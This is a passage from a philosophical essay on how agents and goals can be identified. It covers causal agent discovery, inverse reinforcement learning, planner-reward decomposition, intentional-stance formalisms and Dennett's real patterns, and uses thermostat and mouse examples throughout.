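Here $S$ is the agent's state, $E$ is the environment's state, and $Q$ is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the change in each state depends on both states. The third introduces an asymmetry, because during some interval $T$ the agent's state changes $p$, which stands for some of the conditions in $Q$, and there is no matching equation in which $E$ changes $p$.

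Before the jump, the conditions in $Q$ include solid rock under the diver's feet. A sequence of muscle movements, which are changes in $S$, takes the diver over the edge and changes $p$ by replacing support with free fall. The first two equations then continue to apply, with the diver now falling under gravity. The same movements a few metres from the edge would have produced only a hop, so what an agent can modulate depends on the rest of $Q$. An agent doesn't have to modulate constantly, but it must do so systematically and repeatedly. The environment may also change $p$ by accident, for example if the edge crumbles.

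This separates the diver from someone blown off the cliff by a gust of wind. It may not separate the diver from a walker who doesn't notice the edge, because the walker's own leg movements also replace support with free fall. The walker lacks the diver's aim. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that an action is somehow aimed at an outcome and that modulation doesn't fully cover this. They leave it to normativity, so their account of the source of action is incomplete without an account of goals.

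They concede that the modeller chooses whether to treat something as a parameter, like $p$, or as a variable, like $S$ or $E$. In the earlier thermostat model, $dx/dt = a(u - x) + by$, this choice determines whether there is any modulation and which system does it. Suppose we treat $y$, which is 1 when the boiler is on and 0 when it is off, as the state of the thermostat and $x$ as the state of the room. Each affects the other, but no parameter changes, so there is no modulation. Now suppose we treat the bend in the thermostat's temperature-sensing metal strip as its state, and write $p$ in place of $by$. When the strip bends far enough, $p$ jumps between 0 and $b$, so the thermostat modulates its interaction with the room. If we instead describe the switch as moving toward a resting position set by the temperature, the room modulates the thermostat. The temperature follows the same course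 in all three descriptions.

Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are not parameters that one could rewrite as variables. This is true of a model that treats the rock as a fixed limit on where the diver can stand. A more detailed model could represent the rock's support as a force that depends on its distance from the diver's feet, which would make the edge part of an ordinary interaction between variables. They say that a principled way to identify the asymmetry would be highly desirable, and suggest comparing the complexity of the mechanisms that generate behaviour with the complexity of the interaction. But they expect that further progress will probably require connecting the source of action with norms.

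### What the system would have done otherwise

In *Discovering Agents* (2022; journal version 2023), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is just as well suited to its effect, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

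This criterion handles the earlier cases well, and its answers don't depend on who supplied the energy. If someone drained the sea and told the diver, the diver would stay on the cliff, whereas the careless walker would fall anyway. If tilting a wing began to turn the bird the opposite way, the bird would presumably learn to tilt the other one. A Parkinson's tremor would continue regardless of its effects.

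Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs to make the idea exact. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from $W$ to $V$ if changing $W$, with everything else held fixed, can change $V$. The change has to be an intervention, in which the experimenter sets $W$ directly and overrides whatever normally determines it. The graph therefore has no arrow from the barometer needle to the storm, because pushing the needle down does not produce a storm.

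They then give each ordinary variable $V$ a mechanism variable, $\tilde V$, which represents the rule by which $V$ depends on its causes. Intervening on $V$ is like moving an animal once to a different spot, while intervening on $\tilde V$ is like permanently changing the layout of its cage, which gives it time to learn the new one.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The last variable, $U$, is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

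$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. A mouse with enough experience goes right. The mechanism variables are the mouse's rule for choosing ($\tilde D$), the slipperiness of the ice ($\tilde X$) and the usual place of the cheese ($\tilde U$). The procedure then has four steps.

1. Change one mechanism at a time and see which others respond. If $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the chance of success on the right drops to 0.3 and the mouse learns to go left. The same happens if $p$ falls to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips. Both $\tilde U$ and $\tilde X$ therefore have arrows to $\tilde D$.
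2. Find out what matters to the mouse for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice. Its position mattered only as a means. Nothing in the model lies beyond the cheese, so the response to $\tilde U$ passes this check.
3. Find out whether the mouse adjusts because of what its choice brings about. If it lands in a random square whatever it chooses, moving the cheese no longer changes its choice. The response to $\tilde U$ passes this check too.
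4. Label the variables. The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ has passed both checks, so $D$ is a decision and $U$ is the utility it serves. The model contains one agent.

The thermostat shows why the third step is needed. Its switch is on more often in winter than in summer, as if it were responding to how heating affects the room. But if someone cuts the wire to the boiler, the switch still turns on when the room is cold, so it isn't responding to the effects of switching.

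Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that agents always choose optimally and never switch between equally good options without a reason, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Real mice and laboratories do not meet these conditions. The proof also assumes that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way the second and third steps test for. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds whatever fits the definition, but it does not show that the definition is right.

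### How the agent can disappear

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Suppose the mouse's claws leave scratches on the ice, and four people study the same mouse.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice, position, cheese | Choice | Cheese |
| Position, cheese | Position | Cheese |
| Choice, position | Choice | Position |
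| Choice, scratches | None | None |

The second and third rows follow a general rule from Kenton and colleagues. If a model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions. If a model leaves out a utility, the procedure labels the variables that directly affect that utility as utilities. In their example, the variables are a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. The procedure labels the blueprint as the decision if the modeller includes all three, but the thermometer if the modeller leaves out the blueprint. They consider the second result not unreasonable, since somebody did decide to make the thermometer that way.

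In the last row, the procedure finds no agent. Changing the hardness of the ice, so that claws mark it differently, does not affect which way the mouse goes. No mechanism responds to any other, and the procedure treats the model as an ordinary chain of causes.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a choice of variables is a kind of frame and that what counts as a decision or a utility is "frame-dependent". The journal version of their paper describes the discovery of agents as "relative to a frame". Abel and colleagues base their claim about the source of action on this dependence. They hold that in some cases one plausible choice of variables identifies an agent and another rules it out, so the conclusion depends entirely on an arbitrary choice.

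"Entirely" is too strong, because the mouse's behaviour also matters. If we replaced the mouse with a rock, every row of the table would read "none". The last row also gives little reason to doubt that there was an agent. Someone who records only choices and scratches has found no agent *among those variables*, and will find one after adding the cheese. One could therefore say that a system is a source of action if at least one properly specified model identifies it as one. On that definition, a system is still an agent when a model omits the variable needed to detect it.

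A disagreement over labels is harder to dismiss because no information is missing. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. They describe a mouse that sees the cheese on its left or right and walks toward it. They consider their model of the mouse essentially the same causal model as the earlier one, but it treats the cheese's location as an ordinary variable instead of a mechanism. The procedure finds an agent in the earlier model but not in this one. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring goal-directedness without mechanism variables, but they say that their measure also depends heavily on the choice of variables.

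### A law of one's own

An arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because motor neurons fire, the neurons fire because of activity in the motor cortex, and so on. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue that there is no clear place to stop tracing these causes back, so causes of this kind can't explain how an act begins. They count *Discovering Agents* among the approaches that model agents from the outside. They want a cause that arises within the system, which they call an internal intervention, and they look for it at a coarse-grained level. A coarse-grained description groups many physical states together, as a room's temperature groups many different motions of its air molecules.

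The difficulty is that a coarse-grained quantity can't change unless something changes underneath it. Let $x$ be the detailed physical state and $X = b(x)$ the coarse-grained one. A law in which $X$ appears to make a difference, such as $x_{t+1} = p(x_t, X_t)$, is the same as

$$x_{t+1} = p(x_t, b(x_t)) = p'(x_t),$$

and $X$ has dropped out. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that a coarse-grained quantity of this sort is an epiphenomenon, meaning that it accompanies the physical process without affecting it.

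Their solution is to have several coarse-grained quantities and a list that specifies how to combine them. Let $X^1$ and $X^2$ be functions that two neural networks compute, each of which depends on the strengths of the network's connections. The pair of lists $[1,2]$ and $[2,1]$ stands for the equation $X^1X^2 = X^2X^1$, which says that applying the functions in either order gives the same result. The difference between the two sides is an error, and the physical level adjusts the connections to reduce it. With a different pair of lists, the networks have a different equation to satisfy. If $c$ stands for the lists and $\varepsilon(c_t)$ for the resulting error, and we leave out other inputs, the system follows two laws:

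$$x_{t+1} = p(x_t, \varepsilon(c_t)), \qquad c_{T+1} = P(c_T).$$

The lists are not a function of the connections, so they can change while $x$ stays the same. For Ohmura and colleagues, such a change is the internal intervention that starts an act, and the law $P$ plays the role of the "I". They argue that their model meets all three of the 2009 conditions. The source of action is asymmetrical because the upper level sets the equation and the lower level can only work to satisfy it. They are more cautious about normativity because they don't yet know how such a system would arrive at *meaningful* goals.

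A simple heating system with a built-in clock fits these equations. By day it keeps the bedroom as warm as the living room, and by night as warm as the hall. The average temperature of each room is a coarse-grained quantity. The clock determines which two rooms the system compares, following its own law regardless of the temperatures. The radiator valves then reduce the difference. If $P$ is the "I", the clock is the "I" of this system. Ohmura and colleagues could reply that somebody else set the clock, but their formal conditions require only that the law operate within the system, which it does.

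The description of the heating system still depends on the modeller's choice of coarse-graining $b$ and, more importantly, of what to include in $x$. The clock stores the current pair of rooms in a memory chip, which is as physical as the valves. If we include the chip's state in $x$, a single law describes the whole system, and the lists become one more coarse-grained quantity that the law does not need. So $c$ is independent of the physical level only if we exclude the chip that stores it from that level. *Causal Stance* (2026), which develops the same model, holds that the two levels "share the same physical entities", so excluding the chip is harder to justify.

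Ohmura and colleagues separate the levels by the criterion that lists are discrete and physical states are continuous. But a chip stores its digits as voltages, which are also continuous. The digits look discrete only because we group the voltages into "high" and "low", which is another coarse-graining. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (2026), a later paper on the model, answers a different objection. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if the physical state of the brain is enough to produce what happens next, higher-level causes add nothing. The paper replies that Kim did not consider a higher level with several elements. That may be so, but having several elements doesn't prevent us from including the chip in $x$.

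None of this makes self-determination depend on anyone's interests. Two people who agree about what belongs in $x$ will agree about whether there is a second law. But the formalism doesn't specify what belongs in $x$, and experiments can't yet determine it either. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to intervene on the discrete states of a real brain.

### What experiments can settle

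The choices between parameter and variable, mechanism and ordinary variable, and list and physical state all require someone to decide what counts as a rule of the interaction and what counts as a move within it. Experiments can narrow down this decision but can't settle it on their own, because an experimenter needs variables before intervening on them.

Some sets of variables are unsuitable for experiments. Kenton and colleagues require that each variable can clearly be measured and set, and that no value of one rules out a value of another. A model can't include both the temperature of a room and whether the room is above 20 degrees, because nobody can set these independently. In the earlier example of two bits that swap places, the rule excludes a model with both bits and the variable U, which records whether they differ. It still allows a model with only A and U, because one can change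 U and leave A alone by flipping B. Kenton and colleagues also advise modellers to choose variables they care about. An observer's interests affect which questions the observer investigates, but not how the experiments turn out.

Experiments can also show that a model is wrong. Some reinforcement learning programs consist of an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. According to Kenton and colleagues, a seemingly reasonable diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence the actual reward. Their procedure rules out this diagram because the actor's policy changes when the critic's predictions do, and it identifies both the actor and the critic as agents.

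But they also accept a simpler diagram that omits the critic's predictions and shows a single agent pursuing reward. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note that the earlier work gave no argument for accepting this diagram, and they supply one. They use causal abstraction, a theory of when a coarse model is faithful to a detailed one. Roughly, each intervention on the coarse model must correspond to interventions on the detailed model, with matching results. The one-agent model of the actor and critic meets this condition, so the program contains two agents at one level of detail and one at another, and the two descriptions are exactly related. This is closer to the physicist's rule for converting speeds between frames than anything Abel and colleagues provide, although it only converts the more detailed description into the less detailed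 one.

Causal abstraction doesn't settle what counts as a mechanism, but Kenton and colleagues' remarks on repeated trials help. A change to a mechanism lasts through many trials, so the mouse can learn about it, whereas a change to an ordinary variable affects one trial after the mouse has finished learning. This partly answers MacDermott and colleagues, because the label "mechanism" has content if it means that something stays fixed long enough for the system to adapt. The modeller still has to choose how long that is.

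Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on this choice. Suppose someone replaces the boiler with a cooler, so that $b$ becomes negative. The thermostat still follows the rule $y = 1$ if $x < c$, so it goes on cooling a room that is already too cold. Because it never adapts, Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most reinforcement learning programs. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the finished policy, which no longer learns, does not.

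The same applies to living things. A bacterium that swims toward sugar because evolution gave it a fixed response would keep doing so even if sugar became useless to it, and only its lineage would adapt. The bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues chose could stop on its own, because its swimming depends on its metabolism. An experimenter could in principle test any of these systems, over a day or over many generations, and the results would not depend on who ran the test. But the experimenter would first have to know whether to test the device on the wall alone or together with its designers.

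## Normativity: why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

If the broken thermostat's goal is to send the instruction "20 degrees", it never fails. Abel and colleagues add that one could credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. These descriptions fit the behaviour perfectly. If they seem empty, the reason may be that a goal someone has copied from the behaviour leaves no room for failure.

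### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, or a record of behaviour, and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave some of the first methods for doing this. They called the main obstacle "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is always zero, so every policy earns the same total and is optimal. The zero reward therefore fits a working thermostat, a broken one, and one that overheats the room.

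Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, which excludes the zero reward. *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field in The Gradient, also calls some of the possible rewards "just silly" and looks for one that captures something about the task. This makes sense for an engineer who already knows that the expert is trying to do something. It is less helpful here, because the question is whether the thermostat has a goal at all, and the zero reward may be the right answer. The heuristic also fails to identify the broken thermostat as broken, because if rewards can depend on the instruction sent, a reward for sending "20 degrees" separates its policy from all others.

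Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, still start from the "feasible set" of rewards that explain an expert's behaviour. These rewards can lead to different policies in a new setting, so choosing a policy requires a further criterion.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a policy leaves open. They consider an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, so that it usually takes the better action but sometimes takes a worse one. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that this leads to state $s'$, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards and $\lambda$ the weight of the bonus. The rewards that produce this policy are all those of the form

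$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. It represents how much the agent can expect to earn from that state onwards. Someone who knows the policy perfectly still knows nothing about $v$, which leaves one free number for each state.

For example, suppose a room is either cold or warm, switching the boiler on makes it warm at the next step, and leaving the boiler off makes it cold. A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, 99 times out of 100. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the rewards that fit this behaviour include these two.

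| Choice of $v$ | Cold, switch on | Cold, switch off | Warm, switch on | Warm, switch off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 in both states | −0.01 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 0 when cold, 10 when warm | −9.01 | −4.61 | −3.61 | 9.99 |

In the first row, switching on in the cold gives a higher immediate reward than leaving the switch off. In the second, it gives a lower immediate reward but leads to a warm room, where the reward is large. Switching on is a goal in itself for the first thermostat and a means to warmth for the second, yet the two behave identically.

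A change of environment can distinguish the two rewards. If someone replaces the boiler with a cooler, an agent with the second reward will leave the switch off in the cold, because that now warms the room. An agent with the first reward will still switch on in the cold, and so will the thermostat. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant, if the agent behaves optimally for the same reward in both. The boiler and the cooler are different enough for the theorem to apply, and the thermostat's behaviour fits only the first reward. On this analysis, the thermostat's goal is to switch on in the cold and off in the warm, and the temperature has no value of its own.

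A householder might reasonably object that the thermostat is meant to keep the room warm and has failed to detect that the boiler is gone. The theorem rules out this description because it assumes an agent that knows how its environment works and plans accordingly. Without that assumption, we can infer much less about a system's goal from its behaviour.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

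People often fail, in systematic ways, to get what they want, so inferring what someone wants also requires working out how well they plan. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person's planning as a function $p$, called a planner, that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, bias and error. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

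Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. They then describe three simple planner-reward pairs that exist for every policy. For the working thermostat, let $R$ be 1 when it follows its rule (on in the cold, off in the warm) and 0 when it does the opposite.

| Planner | Reward | Why the switch is on in the cold |
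| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | $R$ | On earns 1 and off earns 0 |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | $-R$ | On earns −1 and off earns 0 |
| Indifferent: follows the rule whatever the reward | 0 | The reward plays no part |

Three thermostats can behave identically even if the first has the goal of following its rule and always succeeds, the second has the goal of breaking its rule and always chooses wrongly, and the third has no goal. The same is possible with a more natural reward, such as how close the room is to 20 degrees. If the signs are flipped, the thermostat's goal is to keep the room away from 20 degrees, but it always chooses actions that bring the room there.

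Watching for longer won't identify the goal, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. Changing the environment need not help either, since a sufficiently odd planner can account for whatever the thermostat does when it is connected to a cooler.

Which of the three pairs is right matters, even though all three predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, accepts that when scientific theories make identical predictions, one can use either. Preferences are different because people also act on them. Someone who wanted to do the thermostat a favour would keep the room at 20 degrees on one reading, keep it well away from 20 on another, and do nothing on the third. Armstrong and Mindermann quantify the risk using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. A policy's regret is how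 far it falls short of the best possible reward. Whatever policy the helper adopts, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that looking for the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, although most people would do so and reject the perverse planner as contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

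1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. It also takes very little code to get from the policy to each of the three pairs. The indifferent planner is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The reward $R$ checks whether an action matches the policy. The perverse pair needs two extra minus signs.
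3. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

Negation also causes trouble for sensible interpretations. If $(p, R)$ is the right account of someone, then $(-p, -R)$ is almost as simple and makes the same predictions, but gives the person the opposite goal.

The argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the right pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as negation are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Still, a language designed to favour the right pair would not help anyone who didn't already know which pair was right.

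They also conjecture that the sensible account of a human being is considerably more complex than the three simple pairs, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A full account would have to state the size of every bias, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for a thermostat, because "keep the room at 20 degrees" is about as short as the thermostat's rule. For the thermostat, simplicity neither selects nor rejects the sensible reading.

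However, the perverse planner is an odd interpretation, because something that reliably brings about 20 degrees, and never does anything else about the temperature, doesn't dread 20 degrees in any ordinary sense. An observer taking Dennett's intentional stance assumes from the start that the system is a rational agent, which rules out this interpretation. One can argue that the word "goal" implies some competence at getting what one wants. If so, rejecting the perverse planner only settles what the word means and does not make goals depend on an observer.

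This reply works against total perversity but not against ordinary error. If someone connects the thermostat to a cooler, we could say that it still has the goal of a warm room and is making a mistake, or that its goal was only ever to follow its rule. Both are acceptable uses of "goal", but they differ in how much failure they allow. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that would decide such cases normative assumptions, and they compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". They also note that people largely agree about what other people want, and infer that people must share many of these assumptions. The assumptions may therefore be much less arbitrary than the theorem alone suggests.

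Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a human has a true reward function, and ask whether an observer could discover it. Their conclusion is about what one can learn from behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept all of it and reply that one should look for norms in how a system is organised, not in its policy.

### Every system fits some beliefs and goals

One can also keep the planner perfect and vary the beliefs instead. A thermostat that keeps switching on a cooler in a cold room behaves perfectly rationally if it believes the cooler is a boiler. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which systems one can describe this way. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, contains the proofs.

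They represent a system by a *transducer*, which captures its outward behaviour but not its internal workings. A transducer has finite sets of inputs and outputs, and assigns a probability to each output. After producing an output and receiving an input, it becomes another transducer with its own probabilities. For example, the working thermostat becomes a transducer that is certain to output "on" whenever it receives a cold reading.

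A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that takes the system's actions as input and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system can't see. The goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. The teleo-environment represents the world the system supposedly believes it is in and what it supposedly wants, and it may be nothing like the real world. If the system's policy does at least as well as any other in a given teleo-environment, McGregor and colleagues consider it permissible to attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system.

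One can always describe a system as pursuing some goal, because the goal may be hopeless. In the "doom environment", success never occurs. Every policy has a success probability of zero, so every policy is optimal, just as every policy is optimal for a zero reward.

A reading of a system's beliefs and goal is more informative if it fits only one policy, because someone who knew the beliefs and the goal could then work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a reading exists for all deterministic systems and for no others.

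A random system can't be the only optimal system for any goal. Suppose a thermostat tosses a coin once, then switches on in the cold if the coin lands heads but stays off if it lands tails. Its chance of success is the average of the chances of two deterministic thermostats, one that switches on in the cold and one that stays off. At least one of these does at least as well as the average, so the coin-tossing thermostat is never the only optimal one.

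In the other direction, McGregor and colleagues construct a suitable teleo-environment for any deterministic policy. It returns readings at random and gives the system a 3/4 chance of success at each step for as long as the system has followed the policy. After the first departure, it becomes the doom environment. A system that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs from it at step $k$ has only $k$ chances, so it succeeds with probability $1 - (1/4)^k$, which is less than 1. In effect, to interpret a thermostat this way is to attribute to it the belief that it will lose any chance of success if it ever departs from its actual behaviour.

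The broken thermostat is deterministic, so it has a reading of this kind too, and so does the rock. If a system has only one possible output, it has only one possible policy, and every teleo-environment singles out that policy.

McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If being an agent means being optimal for some combination of beliefs and goal, agents have no special feature in their behaviour for an experimenter to detect, even if the experimenter knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs.

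The theorem doesn't show that all readings are equally good. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They doubt that the all-or-nothing belief in their construction would ever usefully explain a real agent. The theorem also doesn't show that nothing really has goals, since they set aside whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions.

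Its dividing line also depends on someone first choosing what counts as an input and which policies to compare. Suppose a householder turns the thermostat's dial unpredictably. The thermostat's behaviour is deterministic if the dial counts as an input and random if it doesn't. McGregor and colleagues illustrate the choice of policies with a driver who has to pass the first motorway exit and take the second, but can't remember whether any exits have gone by. The driver must take each exit with the same probability $p$, so the chance of success is $(1-p)p$, which is highest when $p$ is 1/2. Tossing a coin is therefore uniquely optimal among policies without memory, but a driver with a memory would pass one exit and take the next.

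### Beliefs that must follow Bayes' rule

Requiring beliefs to change sensibly as evidence comes in generally doesn't rule out the stranger readings if those readings are based on behaviour alone. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, it remains optimal after each step for an updated one. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, with the extra assumption that success has not yet occurred. Once success has occurred, nothing the system does makes any difference. The result can fail for systems with limited memory, but otherwise a sensible update is always available.

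The requirement becomes stricter if each belief has to correspond to something inside the machine. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) starts with a machine that has an internal state $m$ and an output $\omega(m)$ that depends only on that state. An input $i$ moves the machine to a new state $m'$. To interpret the machine, one supplies a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) and a map $\psi$. The POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state of the world, $h$, and has to choose actions using imperfect signals to maximise expected reward. The map gives the probability $\psi(h \mid m)$ that the machine assigns to $h$ when it is in state $m$.

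The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions. First, whenever the machine moves from $m$ to $m'$ on an input that the interpretation treats as possible, its beliefs must change by Bayes' rule:

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_h \kappa(h', i \mid h, \omega(m))\,\psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h,h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, \omega(m))\,\psi(h \mid m)}.$$

Here $\kappa(h', i \mid h, a)$ is the probability, according to the interpretation, that action $a$ in state $h$ leads to state $h'$ and input $i$. Second, the output must be the best action given those beliefs: $\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$, where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy for the POMDP.

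A thermostat with two internal states shows how the first condition excludes interpretations. A cold reading puts it in the state ON and a warm reading in the state OFF. Suppose we interpret it as believing that the room's temperature never changes and that its thermometer is right 90% of the time. If it starts from even odds, one cold reading should make it 90% sure that the room is cold, and a second should make it about 99% sure. But the thermostat is in the state ON after each reading, and one state can't stand for two different beliefs, so the interpretation is inconsistent. A thermostat would need more internal states to become surer as the evidence accumulated.

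Two other interpretations pass. We can say that the thermostat believes its thermometer is always right, so that ON stands for certainty that the room is cold. Or we can say it believes that the thermometer is right 90% of the time and that the room is equally likely to be cold or warm at each step, regardless of its earlier temperature or what the boiler does. Each cold reading then justifies exactly 90% confidence that the room is cold, however many came before. If the reward is 1 for having the boiler on in a cold room or off in a warm one, and 0 otherwise, the thermostat's outputs are optimal under both interpretations.

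Biehl and Virgo show that a less trivial machine can also pass, using a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. If the number is 0 and the input is 1, the machine's update rule gives 15/20 − 1/2 = 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the same result. In the POMDP, a world in state 2 has a 1/2 chance of moving to state 1, and the input 1 has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2, so the new probability of state 1 is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's rule is ordinary arithmetic and can be stated without probability, but it matches Bayes' rule at every step.

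Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with a consistent interpretation of it as solving a POMDP. The two-state thermostat therefore isn't an agent on its own, and it forms different agents under the interpretation where its thermometer is always right and the one where it is right 90% of the time. Agency is then explicitly relative to an interpretation, but nobody's attitudes affect whether a given pair qualifies. Anyone who knows how the machine works can check the equations and get the same result.

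The real environment doesn't affect which interpretations are consistent either. The equations include the machine's states, inputs and outputs, and the world that the interpretation attributes to it, but not the world it is actually in. A disconnected thermostat in a drawer has the same consistent interpretations as one on the wall. Biehl and Virgo intend this, because an agent can reason consistently from a false picture of the world. They contrast it with earlier work on the free-energy principle, which derived the system's model from its actual surroundings and so couldn't represent a mistaken model. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they consider only the machine as it is now, not the process that created it.

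Biehl and Virgo's conditions limit beliefs much more than goals. If we keep the belief in a perfect thermometer and set every reward to zero, any action is optimal and the interpretation is still consistent. The conditions exclude the perverse planner, but only because the definition requires optimal action, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. The broken thermostat satisfies the conditions because it needs only one internal state, so its beliefs never have to change, and a reward for sending "20 degrees" makes its output optimal. The conditions are also too strict in one respect, as Biehl and Virgo acknowledge, because they require exact Bayesian updating and so exclude systems that only approximate it.

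Biehl and Virgo's equations would let a researcher check any proposed interpretation in Barandiaran and colleagues' test, where the variables have no labels. But many interpretations would pass, including some with no goal. To choose among them, the researcher could compare how well they predict the system's behaviour, or look for a norm in what the system needs to keep existing.

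## Scoring goal attributions by how well they predict

Every system's behaviour fits some goal, so fit alone can't distinguish agents from other systems. In *True Believers*, Dennett set a stricter test. A system has beliefs and desires if treating it as rational makes its behaviour "reliably and voluminously predictable". A lectern fails this test because everyone already knew it would stay put and attributed a desire to stay put to match. A chess computer passes because a player who assumes it wants to win can rule out most of its legal moves without knowing how its circuits work.

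The thermostat barely passes. Dennett granted it about half a dozen beliefs but pointed out none of them has to be about heat. Connected to other equipment, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. A more elaborate thermostat might detect people shivering, buy its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. It could do fewer other jobs without changes, so there would be fewer rival accounts of what its beliefs were about.

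### Patterns that are there to be found

As *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains, the answer to the lectern brings back the worry about a cleverer observer. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people without the intentional stance, because they could calculate every movement on Wall Street from its particles. Dennett replied that they would be missing something objective. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market will respond to all of them in much the same way. The Martians could presumably calculate what each alternative would lead to, but they would already be taking the intentional stance if they grouped them as orders for 500 shares.

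In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) illustrated what he meant by a pattern with a picture of 900 dots, in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions usually takes fewer. By his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. If a tenth of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 420 bits for the exceptions. If half are wrong, it needs about 900, so the rule saves nothing and the pattern is gone.

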